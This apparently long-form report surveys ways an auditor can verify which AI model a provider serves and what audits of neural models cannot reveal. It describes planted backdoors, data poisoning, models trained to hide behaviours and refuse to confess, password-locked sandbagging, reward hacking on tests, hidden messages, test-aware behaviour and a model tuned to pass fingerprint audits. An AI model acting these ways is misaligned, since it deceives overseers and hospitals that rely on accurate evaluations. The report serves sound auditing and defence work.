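F doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. It includes a 4 GB table of one circuit's output for every possible input. The program reproduced parts of the small Qwen3 4B model exactly as four types of GPU had computed them (A100, L40, L40S and H100). In the more complicated part of a layer, it matched all 71 million values. Cankaya also validated a run through the whole model.

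The operator still has to log only one extra number for each step, and the auditor does most of the computation. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors, and that checking ten times as many answers, each much longer, would take about 275. Imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten, which would raise the higher estimate to nearly 3,000 processors, well above the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text.

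The detection estimate is also too high for model substitution. The 3,200 answers give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of them, if each answer is an independent check. But the answers come from 50 batches of 64, and a server normally runs a whole batch through the same weights. If B swapped the model for entire batches, F would in effect have only 50 independent checks and about a 5% chance of catching B. F should pick single answers from many different batches, even though it would then need to know the size of each batch.

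All of these tests ran on NVIDIA GPUs, and none covered training. The imitation program doesn't yet handle models that send each token to only some of their parts, as most frontier models do, although such models did give repeatable results on real GPUs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more things to record, including the driver version, the cache contents and the order of requests, but claims only that these records will make a failed replay easier to diagnose. Exact matching is therefore realistic if B sets up its service for it, but unlikely to work on logs that B kept for other purposes.

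### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

Two models may pick the same token with quite different activations, so comparing only tokens misses useful information. B could save a short summary of the model's activations with each answer, and F could compare it with the activations from its own run.

TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, an alternative from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distance between B's activations and F's. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens.

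Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's original fixed threshold is too coarse to detect quantization. When they fitted a detector to each model, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens. It differs from Activation-DiFR mainly in needing more data. In the hardest case, with the less precise cache and different GPUs on each side, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32 for about the same accuracy.

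Both methods have a serious gap. A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. B could have a cheap model write the doctor's letter, run A's model over the finished letter once, and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues say this would require the same computation B was trying to avoid. However, they also say processing finished text is three to five times faster than writing it, so B might still save money. F could close the gap by also checking the tokens against a shared seed.

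### Zero-knowledge proofs, layer by layer

All the methods so far require F, or someone F trusts, to run the model. The zero-knowledge proofs in Cankaya's backup plan would make this unnecessary. Each proof would show that weights matching a published commitment produced a given answer from a given prompt, so F would only have to check that the commitment is to the weights A evaluated.

The difficulty is the cost. The proof system has to turn every step of the model into equations between whole numbers, and some steps, such as exponentials, have no simple equation. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables of 65,536 precomputed values for these steps. To keep the equations manageable, NanoZK proves each layer separately:

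1. B runs the model and commits to the activations that pass from each layer to the next.
2. For each layer, B proves that the committed weights turn the committed input into the committed output.
3. F checks every proof, and checks that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment.
4. F checks that the first commitment fits the prompt and the last one fits the answer.

If B changed anything in the middle, at least one layer's proof would have to be false. Proving each layer separately reduces memory use and lets several machines work at the same time. B still sees the prompt, as it would in any cloud service.

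Wang's measurements are for very small models. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, represents each token with 768 numbers. The largest complete layer that NanoZK proved used 128 numbers per token and took 94 seconds on one processor. A complete layer using 256 needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. Wang projects that proving GPT-2 Small on a GPU would take 68 seconds per layer, or about 14 minutes for its 12 layers in sequence.

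Wang's comparison with other systems lists 43 seconds for NanoZK and 21.8 seconds for zkGPT. These times are not directly comparable because NanoZK's covers only part of one layer, while zkGPT proves the whole model at once.

Other systems have handled larger models. The 803-second proof behind Cankaya's sampling estimate came from a system called zkLLM and covered one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that, at that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. This assumes a separate proof for every token and may be too high. Lim and Yong (2026) found in *Seal, Then Sample* that doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised a small model's proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work depends on the weights.

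Lim and Yong also ran the largest of these experiments, on Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They divided the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the numbers passed between all of them, and proved that five of the chunks were computed correctly. Producing the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds. But the whole process took about 14 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in the whole-number form that the proof requires. The text could be at most eight tokens long.

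The five chunks always include the two that connect to the prompt and the answer. The other three are chosen at random from 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 has a 3 in 161, or 1.9%, chance of being checked. The auditor also has to choose the sample after the commitments are final. If B's own commitments determined the sample, B could keep making new ones until the sample missed the false chunk. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds in a test on GPT-2.

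This prototype isn't zero-knowledge, because its proofs may reveal information about the weights. The whole-number model also differs slightly from the one customers normally use. In tests on ordinary text, Lim and Yong's whole-number model chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions, but they report no such score for the 70-billion-parameter model. F's proof would cover only the whole-number model, so it would not show that B's fast service had run the original.

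These systems are far from frontier scale. Nobody in these experiments produced a proof for a complete answer of useful length from a model with 70 billion or more parameters. GLM-5.1, the open model in Pour Demain's enclave trial, has about ten times as many parameters as Llama-2-70B, and a hospital's prompts run to thousands of tokens.

### Proving only a sample of requests

If proving every answer takes too much computation, B could prove only a few that F picks. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit for ordinary GPUs, where rounding makes an exact proof of the original run impractical.

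F sends requests that look like any other customer's. While answering, B's server commits to the scores it uses to choose each token. F waits until the answers arrive to reveal which requests were tests and ask for proofs. B then proves how far its scores were from those the declared model would have given at full precision, with the same tokens chosen at each step. Rounding produces small, predictable distances. A different model shifts the distances, and quantization spreads them out.

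In Guo and colleagues' example, B cheats on 10% of requests, and a test exposes a bad answer 1% of the time but never flags a good one. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of catching B, so F again needs to audit about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching B at least once. If B cheated on 1% of requests, F would need to audit about 30,000.

The 10% figure is based on the assumption that B cheats to save money, so it doesn't cover an operator with a reason to alter a few particular letters. The calculation also fails if B can recognise F's requests, so F would have to send them through the hospital's own harness, with realistic patient files.

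Guo and colleagues report that their system reduces throughput by less than 1%. They treat the computing needed for the proofs as negligible because a large service may handle billions of requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 3,000 proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 670 GPU-hours. A big cloud company could easily supply that, but it would be a lot of computing for an audit of one hospital's service.

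The same proofs can reveal overbilling. Some services charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't see or count. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, invented tokens would show up as steps that the declared model wouldn't have taken.

### Tests without the provider's help

If B doesn't cooperate, F may only be able to send prompts and read the answers. F can still exploit the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. Bruckner (2026) reports in *One Token Is Enough* that when asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

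Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, including requests for a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. To test a service, an auditor compares its answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service. The error rate below is for the threshold at which false alarms and missed impostors are equally common.

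| Questions used (each language counts separately) | Requests, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3% is good for a test that costs a few cents, but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services had swapped their model, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 honest ones. The experiment also tested only swaps to entirely different models. Bruckner expects the test to be sensitive to quantization too, but the error rates don't cover that or models that always reason before answering.

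A service might swap the declared model for another on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for this case, called IRIS. The auditor requests short random strings, such as a series of coin flips, and a classifier scores how unusual each reply would be for the declared model. Before contacting the suspect service, the auditor runs a small pilot on known models to work out how many requests the test will need. That number roughly doubles each time the swapped share of requests halves.

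When a substitute handled 30% of requests, IRIS detected it in 85% of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that the pilot had shown to be distinguishable. If the substitute was one of the models F had sampled in advance, IRIS estimated its share of requests to within four percentage points.

In a live comparison of providers offering the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and in the software that does the arithmetic. F would have to find out which difference caused a flag, since the hospital might object to quantization but not to a different arithmetic library.

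*API-TAIL* (2026) attempts to solve this problem by first adjusting for an overall difference in how random the answers are, which accounts for the effects of many legitimate serving choices. It then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the declared model and compares that count with those from a range of acceptable setups. This test should produce fewer false alarms about harmless differences, but it would probably miss a service that merely sampled more randomly than agreed.

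A provider could also prepare for these tests. Zhang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a project whose researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits. Bruckner argues that F can reword such everyday questions endlessly, and that a provider able to imitate the right answers to all of them might as well run the real model, but this seems too optimistic given GhostPrint.

### What buyers of resold access received

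*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used outside tests to study "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models without letting customers see what runs behind them. Zhang and colleagues reported that about 45.8% of the endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) failed fingerprint verification. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

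Ordinary commercial providers did better, but not perfectly. Bruckner cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. In Bruckner's own survey, 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model differed by more than his threshold, which only the most similar 5% of different-model pairs fall below. His claim that these providers differed more than two distinct models typically do therefore overstates the result. Another endpoint, sold as a company's own flagship model, was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model.

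These figures are not rates of fraud, because a provider may have updated the weights, used a quantized copy with permission or made a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed. They also mention some providers of the open model Kimi K2 whose tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's. Because the hospital rents directly from B, the shadow market is a poor guide to its risk unless B or E buys model access from a reseller.

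### When the signed weights are not the served weights

Even an honest operator may not serve the exact file that A signed. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, while many users run a quantized copy that someone else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied whether an outsider can confirm that such a copy came from the signed original. A signature on the copy wouldn't show this, just as a harness's signature on its log doesn't show that the log is true.

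The strongest check is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of model files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. None of the 198 with usable files recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization exactly. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which the format has no field for.

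Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four of the collections. Following the published information, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in the common 4-bit format. They then supplied two missing settings: whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds once instead of twice, and which parts of the model keep more bits. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor, and five did on an Arm processor.

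F shouldn't accept a near match in place of an exact one, because harmless differences between computers could hide changes spread evenly over about 0.2% of the weights. Liu and Tsai's statistical test also missed a targeted change to a few weights. A fixed compiler setting gave identical files on every computer they tried, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default.

B probably makes its own quantized copy and never publishes it, so the hospital may be worse off than people who download these files. F could ask B to sign a record of the original weights' hash, the calibration data and every setting. F could then repeat the quantization once and use the result as the reference for re-execution. If F used the full-precision weights instead, Token-DiFR would flag B for serving a copy that the contract allows. It would be simpler for A to evaluate and sign the quantized copy.

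An exact match shows only that someone quantized the file faithfully. Liu and Tsai cite earlier work in which an attacker designed full-precision weights so that faithful quantization would produce a harmful model, which would pass the check. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) covers public quantized files that don't work, a more ordinary failure. F would therefore need to test the quantized copy as well as trace its origin.

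### The methods compared

| Method | Who must cooperate | What the auditor must hold | Cost | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing tokens under a shared seed | Operator uses the agreed seed | Weights | No extra computation for the operator; one fast pass for the auditor | 4-bit weights within about 300 tokens; smaller changes within thousands, with some misses |
| Bit-exact re-execution | Operator records settings and batch sizes | Weights, and matching GPUs or a program that imitates them | One extra number per step for the operator; tens to thousands of processors if the auditor has no GPUs | Any change that affects the numbers, even in one answer |
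| Activation fingerprints | Operator saves a summary with each answer | Weights | Up to about 32 bytes per token | 4-bit weights within a few tokens, but not who wrote the text |
| Layer-by-layer proofs | Operator produces the proofs | A commitment to the weights, and the proofs | About 14 minutes projected for GPT-2 Small | Any false step in the layers proved |
| Proofs for a sample of requests | Operator commits to its scores and proves them on demand | A commitment to the weights, and the proofs | Under 1% of throughput, plus about 3,000 proofs | Cheating on at least 10% of requests, and overbilling |
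| Single-token fingerprints | Nobody, if the operator can't recognise the test | A trusted reference service | 120 to 600 very short requests | A completely different model, with 7% to 11% errors |
| Random-string test (IRIS) | Nobody, if the operator can't recognise the test | A trusted reference service and samples from likely substitutes | A number of requests set by a pilot | Full or partial substitution; 85% of cases at a 30% share |
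| Repeating the quantization | Whoever made the copy discloses every setting | Original weights, calibration data and settings | One conversion per copy | A copy that doesn't come from the signed weights, but not which copy is in service |

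## What verified records leave unknown about a neural model

Suppose F has confirmed everything the methods so far can confirm: B serves exactly the weights that A evaluated, nobody has altered the logs, and the gateway's record covers every outside email. F still can't confirm the hospital's remaining claim, that the model behaves in use as A's evaluation report describes. The report covers A's test questions, but doctors will ask others, and F has to judge whether the model will treat those the same way.

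Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise point out that an enclave's attestations don't show that the code behaved correctly. With most software, F could narrow this gap by reading the code.

### Checking a program and checking a model

The mail gateway's specification, for example, might say that no email leaves without a grant naming the recipient. F could find the function that sends mail and confirm that it first calls the grant lookup and that the lookup compares recipients correctly. If no other code can send mail, those findings show that the rule holds for every email, including future ones. F can skip the code that formats dates, because it can't affect the result. Real programs are messier and auditors miss bugs, but each finding is about a part of the code that F can identify.

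A language model has parts too, such as its layers, but they don't correspond to tasks. The same weights process a question about a drug dose, a letter to a specialist and a request to email a newspaper. The rule "ask before sending" isn't written anywhere in the weights, so F can't confirm it by reading them. F also has no specification to check the weights against, because training adjusted them until the outputs scored well, and nobody wrote down what each one was for. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that even developers have limited insight into how their models work internally.

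An experiment by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, illustrates the problem. They trained a hidden behaviour into a model as one set of adjustments to its weights, and a habit of not admitting it as another. Someone could have examined or removed each set separately until they merged the two by adding them together.

Some things inside a model can be located. Tlaie and Farrell list techniques that trace a particular behaviour to particular paths through a model, or erase a concept such as gender from its internal representations to see what changes. But F needs to show that no path leads the model to send mail without asking for approval. F can list every place in the gateway's code that sends mail, but nobody can yet list and check every path through the model, even if F finds one that leads it to ask.

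### Planted behaviour that inspection can't find

F's position is worse if A is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies customers who pay an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In its example, a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company has planted a backdoor, so anyone with a secret key can alter an application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and have it approved. The model is as accurate as promised on ordinary applications.

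They proved two main results, which cover different models:

| What the auditor has | Models covered | What they proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | No efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple kinds: models built on "random Fourier features", and networks with one hidden layer | No efficient method can tell a backdoored model from an honest one |

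Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which is the kind of assumption that encryption relies on.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, which is broader than what they proved for an auditor who holds the weights. That proof doesn't extend to modern language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. They also didn't show that honestly trained models contain backdoors, or that an accidental fault is as hard to find as one deliberately hidden.

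The result still matters for the hospital, because checks on the model's identity would not reveal a backdoor. If A planted one before the evaluation, the evaluated weights contain it, B's copy has the right hash, and every re-run matches. F would have to verify the training as well. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm, but F would also need to supply or check the random numbers used in training. They add that this approach only addresses a trainer who contributes only computing power. A also contributes the expertise, so there is no agreed algorithm against which F could check the training.

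Attackers outside A have more difficulty hiding a backdoor. They might add poisoned examples to A's training data so that the model learns to misbehave whenever an input meets a secret condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the condition reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, the attacker can't make the condition impossible to reconstruct. A condition too hard to learn from labelled examples would never get into the model, and if some number of examples is enough to teach it, a defender with that many can run the same training and learn it too.

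Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret condition was easy to learn, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the condition was chosen to be cryptographically hard.

This helps F only a little. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which Kaneko expects to come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from analysis after an incident. Before an incident, F may not have any. The proof is also about reconstructing a condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists. And it doesn't constrain A, which can write to the weights directly.

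### Experiments with hidden behaviours

These proofs describe what a clever adversary could do in principle. Researchers have also tested how well auditors find hidden behaviours by planting them in models and asking others to look for them.

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One failure among four teams is weak evidence of how much the access mattered. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who know the objective can't take part again. Anthropic researchers therefore later replaced the teams with AI agents working on the same model.

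A harder exercise dealt with sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that performed badly unless they received a password. With the password, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task, which showed that it still had the ability it was hiding. The red team could also enter harmless models, so that auditors who suspected every model would wrongly accuse some. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

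*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made them from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by training each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a tougher method that also penalised confessions.

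The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the auditor must be able to control | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Prompts and instructions | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, from many prompts written by a second model | Prompt format | 58.0% |
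| Having the model write the user's next message, from many such prompts | Prompt format | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, over many such prompts | Start of the answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | As above | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need the model's internals. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models with the tougher training, the same tools averaged about 3.5 to 4 percentage points below chat alone.

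Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. These results don't refute that comparison, because the agent made poor use of its tools for examining the model's internals. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that labels patterns in the activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where it had the raw-text tool without a second model's help, the agent never used the tool. A stronger investigator might get much more out of the same access. An interface like the one proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* would give F this kind of access without the weights, but F should also ask who will interpret the measurements.

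The "black-box" tools at the top of the table also require more access than a doctor has. The hospital's harness adds its own instructions and formatting to every request, so F would need B or A to provide more direct access to the model.

F should be careful about what it infers from finding nothing. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Suppose F initially thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model has a hidden behaviour. If a search would find it 22.2% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance only to about 8%. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models, and at that rate an unsuccessful search would lower the chance to about 1.5%. F can't know which group A's model resembles.

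Both figures probably make F look better than it is. Unlike in the sandbagging game, every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew this. It had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way under investigation as it does in use. Two of the 14 behaviours were designed to violate that assumption. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and another hid messages in its output only when the task appeared to be generating synthetic data. An auditor who never creates these conditions will see only normal behaviour.

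Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Having the model write the user's next message worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to try.

Here the researchers chose the condition. A model could also learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test questions tend to have a distinctive style. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier experiments with models that were aware of being evaluated. Apollo Research bases its case for access to internals on this possibility. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, A's report may describe the test accurately but be wrong about how the model behaves in the hospital.

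F has an advantage over most evaluators here because the audit layer has recorded real requests. A model gets information about its situation only through its input, so if F replays the doctor's 09:14 request with the same patient file, instructions and tool list, the model cannot tell that this is a test. The advantage shrinks as soon as F changes something, for example by replacing the specialist's address with a journalist's to see whether the assistant objects. Replaying requests also covers only situations that have already come up.

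### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is also model output, so it may not reveal whether the model suspected a test or why it picked a recipient. F can prove where the text came from, as with a harness's signed log, but not that it is true or complete.

In the sandbagging game, the organisers let the red team train underperformance directly into the models, so a model didn't have to reason in writing about when to do badly. They made this assumption with future systems in mind and thought it was probably too pessimistic for current ones. If so, reading the reasoning of today's models is still worth F's time, because an incriminating passage is a good lead, though finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

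Models can also mislead auditors by admitting to faults they don't have. In *AuditBench*, models often did this when their activations had been pushed towards honesty. The auditing agent pursued these false confessions, which is one reason it did worse with this technique than with ordinary chat.

### Sound components in an unsound system

F could understand A's model completely and still not know how the assistant will behave, because the model is only one part of it. Suppose F audits three parts separately. The model writes to whichever address the patient's file gives. The harness shortens long files to fit the model's input limit. The gateway delivers only to the recipient that the doctor approved. Each part meets its specification. But if the harness cuts the note saying that the specialist has moved, the model proposes the old clinic, a busy doctor approves it, and the gateway sends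 the scan report to the wrong place.

F couldn't have found this by auditing any part more thoroughly, because no part is faulty. The harness's rule is harmless with one model but dangerous with another that depends on the end of the file.

Other industries audit such combinations as whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had, without adequate review, changed how the control software was integrated, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. One condition the paper takes from aviation is that faults in the whole system need to be tested for at that level.

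They then looked for AI audits that do this. Out of 4,259 documents, 58 treated integration as a central concern. Davis and colleagues sort the places where faults of this kind arise into three groups, which are easy to translate to the hospital:

| Where things meet | A question for F |
| --- | --- |
| Components of one system | Does the harness pass on everything the model needs from the patient's file? |
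| A system and the people and organisation around it | Do doctors read the confirmation box, or just click? |
| Two or more AI systems | If another vendor's model wrote the summary in the file, do its mistakes end up in the assistant's letters? |

F would find little to copy in the existing work. Almost two thirds of the 58 documents propose or outline an approach instead of applying one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. Some audits described as covering a system measured only the model. As an example, Davis and colleagues cite a study of melanoma classifiers that reported figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases a model detects. Under 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and in those the model's provider and the company building on it rarely worked together. In the hospital's case, that would mean A and E each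 auditing their own product.

The search ended in November 2024, so newer work on agents is missing. A review of published methods also can't show how often component audits miss real faults. The argument for testing the whole system is based on examples like the one above and on experience in industries such as aviation.

F can do some of this testing without new technology. It could invent a patient, put a change of address at the end of a long file, and ask a doctor to send the report in the usual way. F would control the mailbox that receives it. The result would apply to that combination of model, harness and instructions. If E changed how the harness shortens files, F would have to repeat the test even if the weights stayed the same.

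### When the auditor is also an AI model

A month of the assistant's conversations is too much for a few people to read, so F will probably have an AI model read them, as incident investigators have begun to do with agents' records. Whether that is an independent check depends on how much F's model has in common with A's.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. In shortened form:

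| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The party under audit reviews itself | The model family | The agent, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The provider or operator, because they keep the logs |
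| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud, with a different model family, vendor and tools | Whoever first wrote the record, but nobody afterwards without detection |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component | Only someone who broke the enclave or its root of trust |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. Suppose the hospital pays F, which earns a 2, and the logs have signatures and outside checkpoints, which earns another 2. The audit still gets a 0 if F reads the logs with a model from the same family as A's. If A or F won't disclose what its system is built on, the middle score can't exceed 1.

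The rule takes the lowest of the three grades because one weakness can undermine an audit. A captured auditor can sign off on anything, and an honest auditor with the same blind spots as the assistant will overlook the same faults. But Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the rule is crude. In tests against their own mathematical model, multiplying the grades predicted the worst-case results slightly better. Averaging them did much worse, overstating the audit's strength in 92% of the possible combinations. Audits with the same lowest grade can also differ greatly, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want the report to include all three grades.

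The arithmetic behind the middle scale comes from reliability engineering, where it describes backup parts that fail together. Let *γ* be the probability that something the two models share makes both miss a fault. If that doesn't happen, each model misses the fault independently with probability *q*. Then:

- each model misses the fault with probability *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*
- both miss it with probability *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*²

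With the invented values *γ* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2, each model misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44% of faults. The share that both miss is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04, or 32.8%. If the models missed faults independently and each still missed 44%, that share would be only 0.44 × 0.44, or 19.4%.

F cares most about the faults that the assistant has missed, since those reach patients. A reviewer that shares the assistant's weakness catches about 25% of them (11.2 out of 44), while an independent reviewer with the same overall accuracy catches 56%.

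A single independent reviewer catches more faults than any number of reviewers from the same family. With two same-family reviewers checking the assistant's work, 30.6% of faults still get past everyone, and adding more can't bring this below 30%.

Nobody knows the right value of *γ* for a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Those judges were rating generated text, not auditing, so the study is only weak evidence that buying from another vendor removes just part of the problem. Models that share nothing may also miss the same faults because those faults are hard to detect. The 30% limit in the example assumes that some faults defeat every model in the family. Two reviewers could show the same pattern of agreement without such faults, and adding more reviewers would then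 keep improving the panel.

According to the paper's abstract, a conventional internal audit reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this figure from assumptions rather than measuring it. They modeled an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assumed that the first agent shares 90% of the second agent's misses, which leaves the second agent catching 9.9% of what the first missed, and that the team reports 60% of what it catches. Multiplying 9.9% by 0.6 gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the researchers say that nobody should quote these numbers as expected detection rates. The model also has no penalty for false findings, so an auditor that flagged every email would score perfectly.

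*AuditBench* doesn't measure the effect of an auditor and its target sharing a model family, because its main results come from a Claude agent auditing Llama models. Measuring this effect would require running auditors from several families, including the target's own, on the same hidden faults.

F can avoid the problem in part of its work by not using a neural model there. A short program, which belongs to no model family, can match the gateway's deliveries to the server's grants, though errors in the export it reads can still make its results wrong. This approach doesn't suit judging whether a letter misleads a patient, so F would want people to check at least a sample of those judgements. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person to issue the final opinion, regardless of how AI was used.

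### The use of knowing which model it was

Someone who favours a separate audit layer could accept these limits and still argue that behavioural testing is worth little without it. Suppose A reports that its model asked for approval in 980 of 1,000 tests. If F has only the report, A may have inflated the figure, or B may be serving a cheaper model to which the figure doesn't apply. F could rule out both if the test ran in an enclave and B's answers were signed as coming from the same weights, provided F trusts the chips and whoever guards them. F could then concentrate on whether the tests resemble the hospital's work.

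The reply is sound for failures as well as test results. If the assistant writes a misleading letter and F knows exactly which weights and instructions produced it, F can run the request again, changing one thing at a time to look for the cause. Other hospitals using the same weights can check whether they have the same problem. If F doesn't know which model wrote the letter, the cause might just as well be a quantized copy that B used for a day. F also can't combine months of observations, because they may describe different models.

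Verified records also let F replace the hospital's claim with one F can test, because F can sample from a complete record of August's emails. If a reviewer finds no misleading letters in 3,000 randomly chosen emails, the earlier formula puts the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, as long as the reviewer catches every misleading letter it reads. If the reviewer catches only 56% of them, the limit rises to about 0.18%. For the same-family reviewer in the example, which catches about a quarter, the limit is about 0.4%.

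A limit of this kind holds for August, and extends to September only if doctors keep making similar requests and neither the model nor its instructions change. It provides almost no evidence about backdoors, since an attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary requests practically never contain. F therefore has to state which weights, harness version, instructions and period the finding covers, and the hospital needs a new finding when any of them changes.

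## Trials with proprietary models and services in use

To find out how A's model handles requests that doctors haven't made yet, F needs new test questions, which stop being a fair test once A has seen them. A also has good reasons to keep its weights from F. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and raises concerns about national security and misuse if the weights leak. An enclave could keep both the questions and the weights secret, but most experiments described so far used open models, and only a few trials have involved systems that a company wanted to protect.

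### A video platform's recommendations

Beers and Toner describe one of the earliest such trials, a 2023 study of the French video platform Dailymotion that involved no language model. The researchers used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets researchers run approved code on another organisation's data without seeing the data. The trial was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in New Zealand to tackle extremist content online.

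Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video. It gave the researchers invented data in the same format so they could write and test their code. They proposed to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

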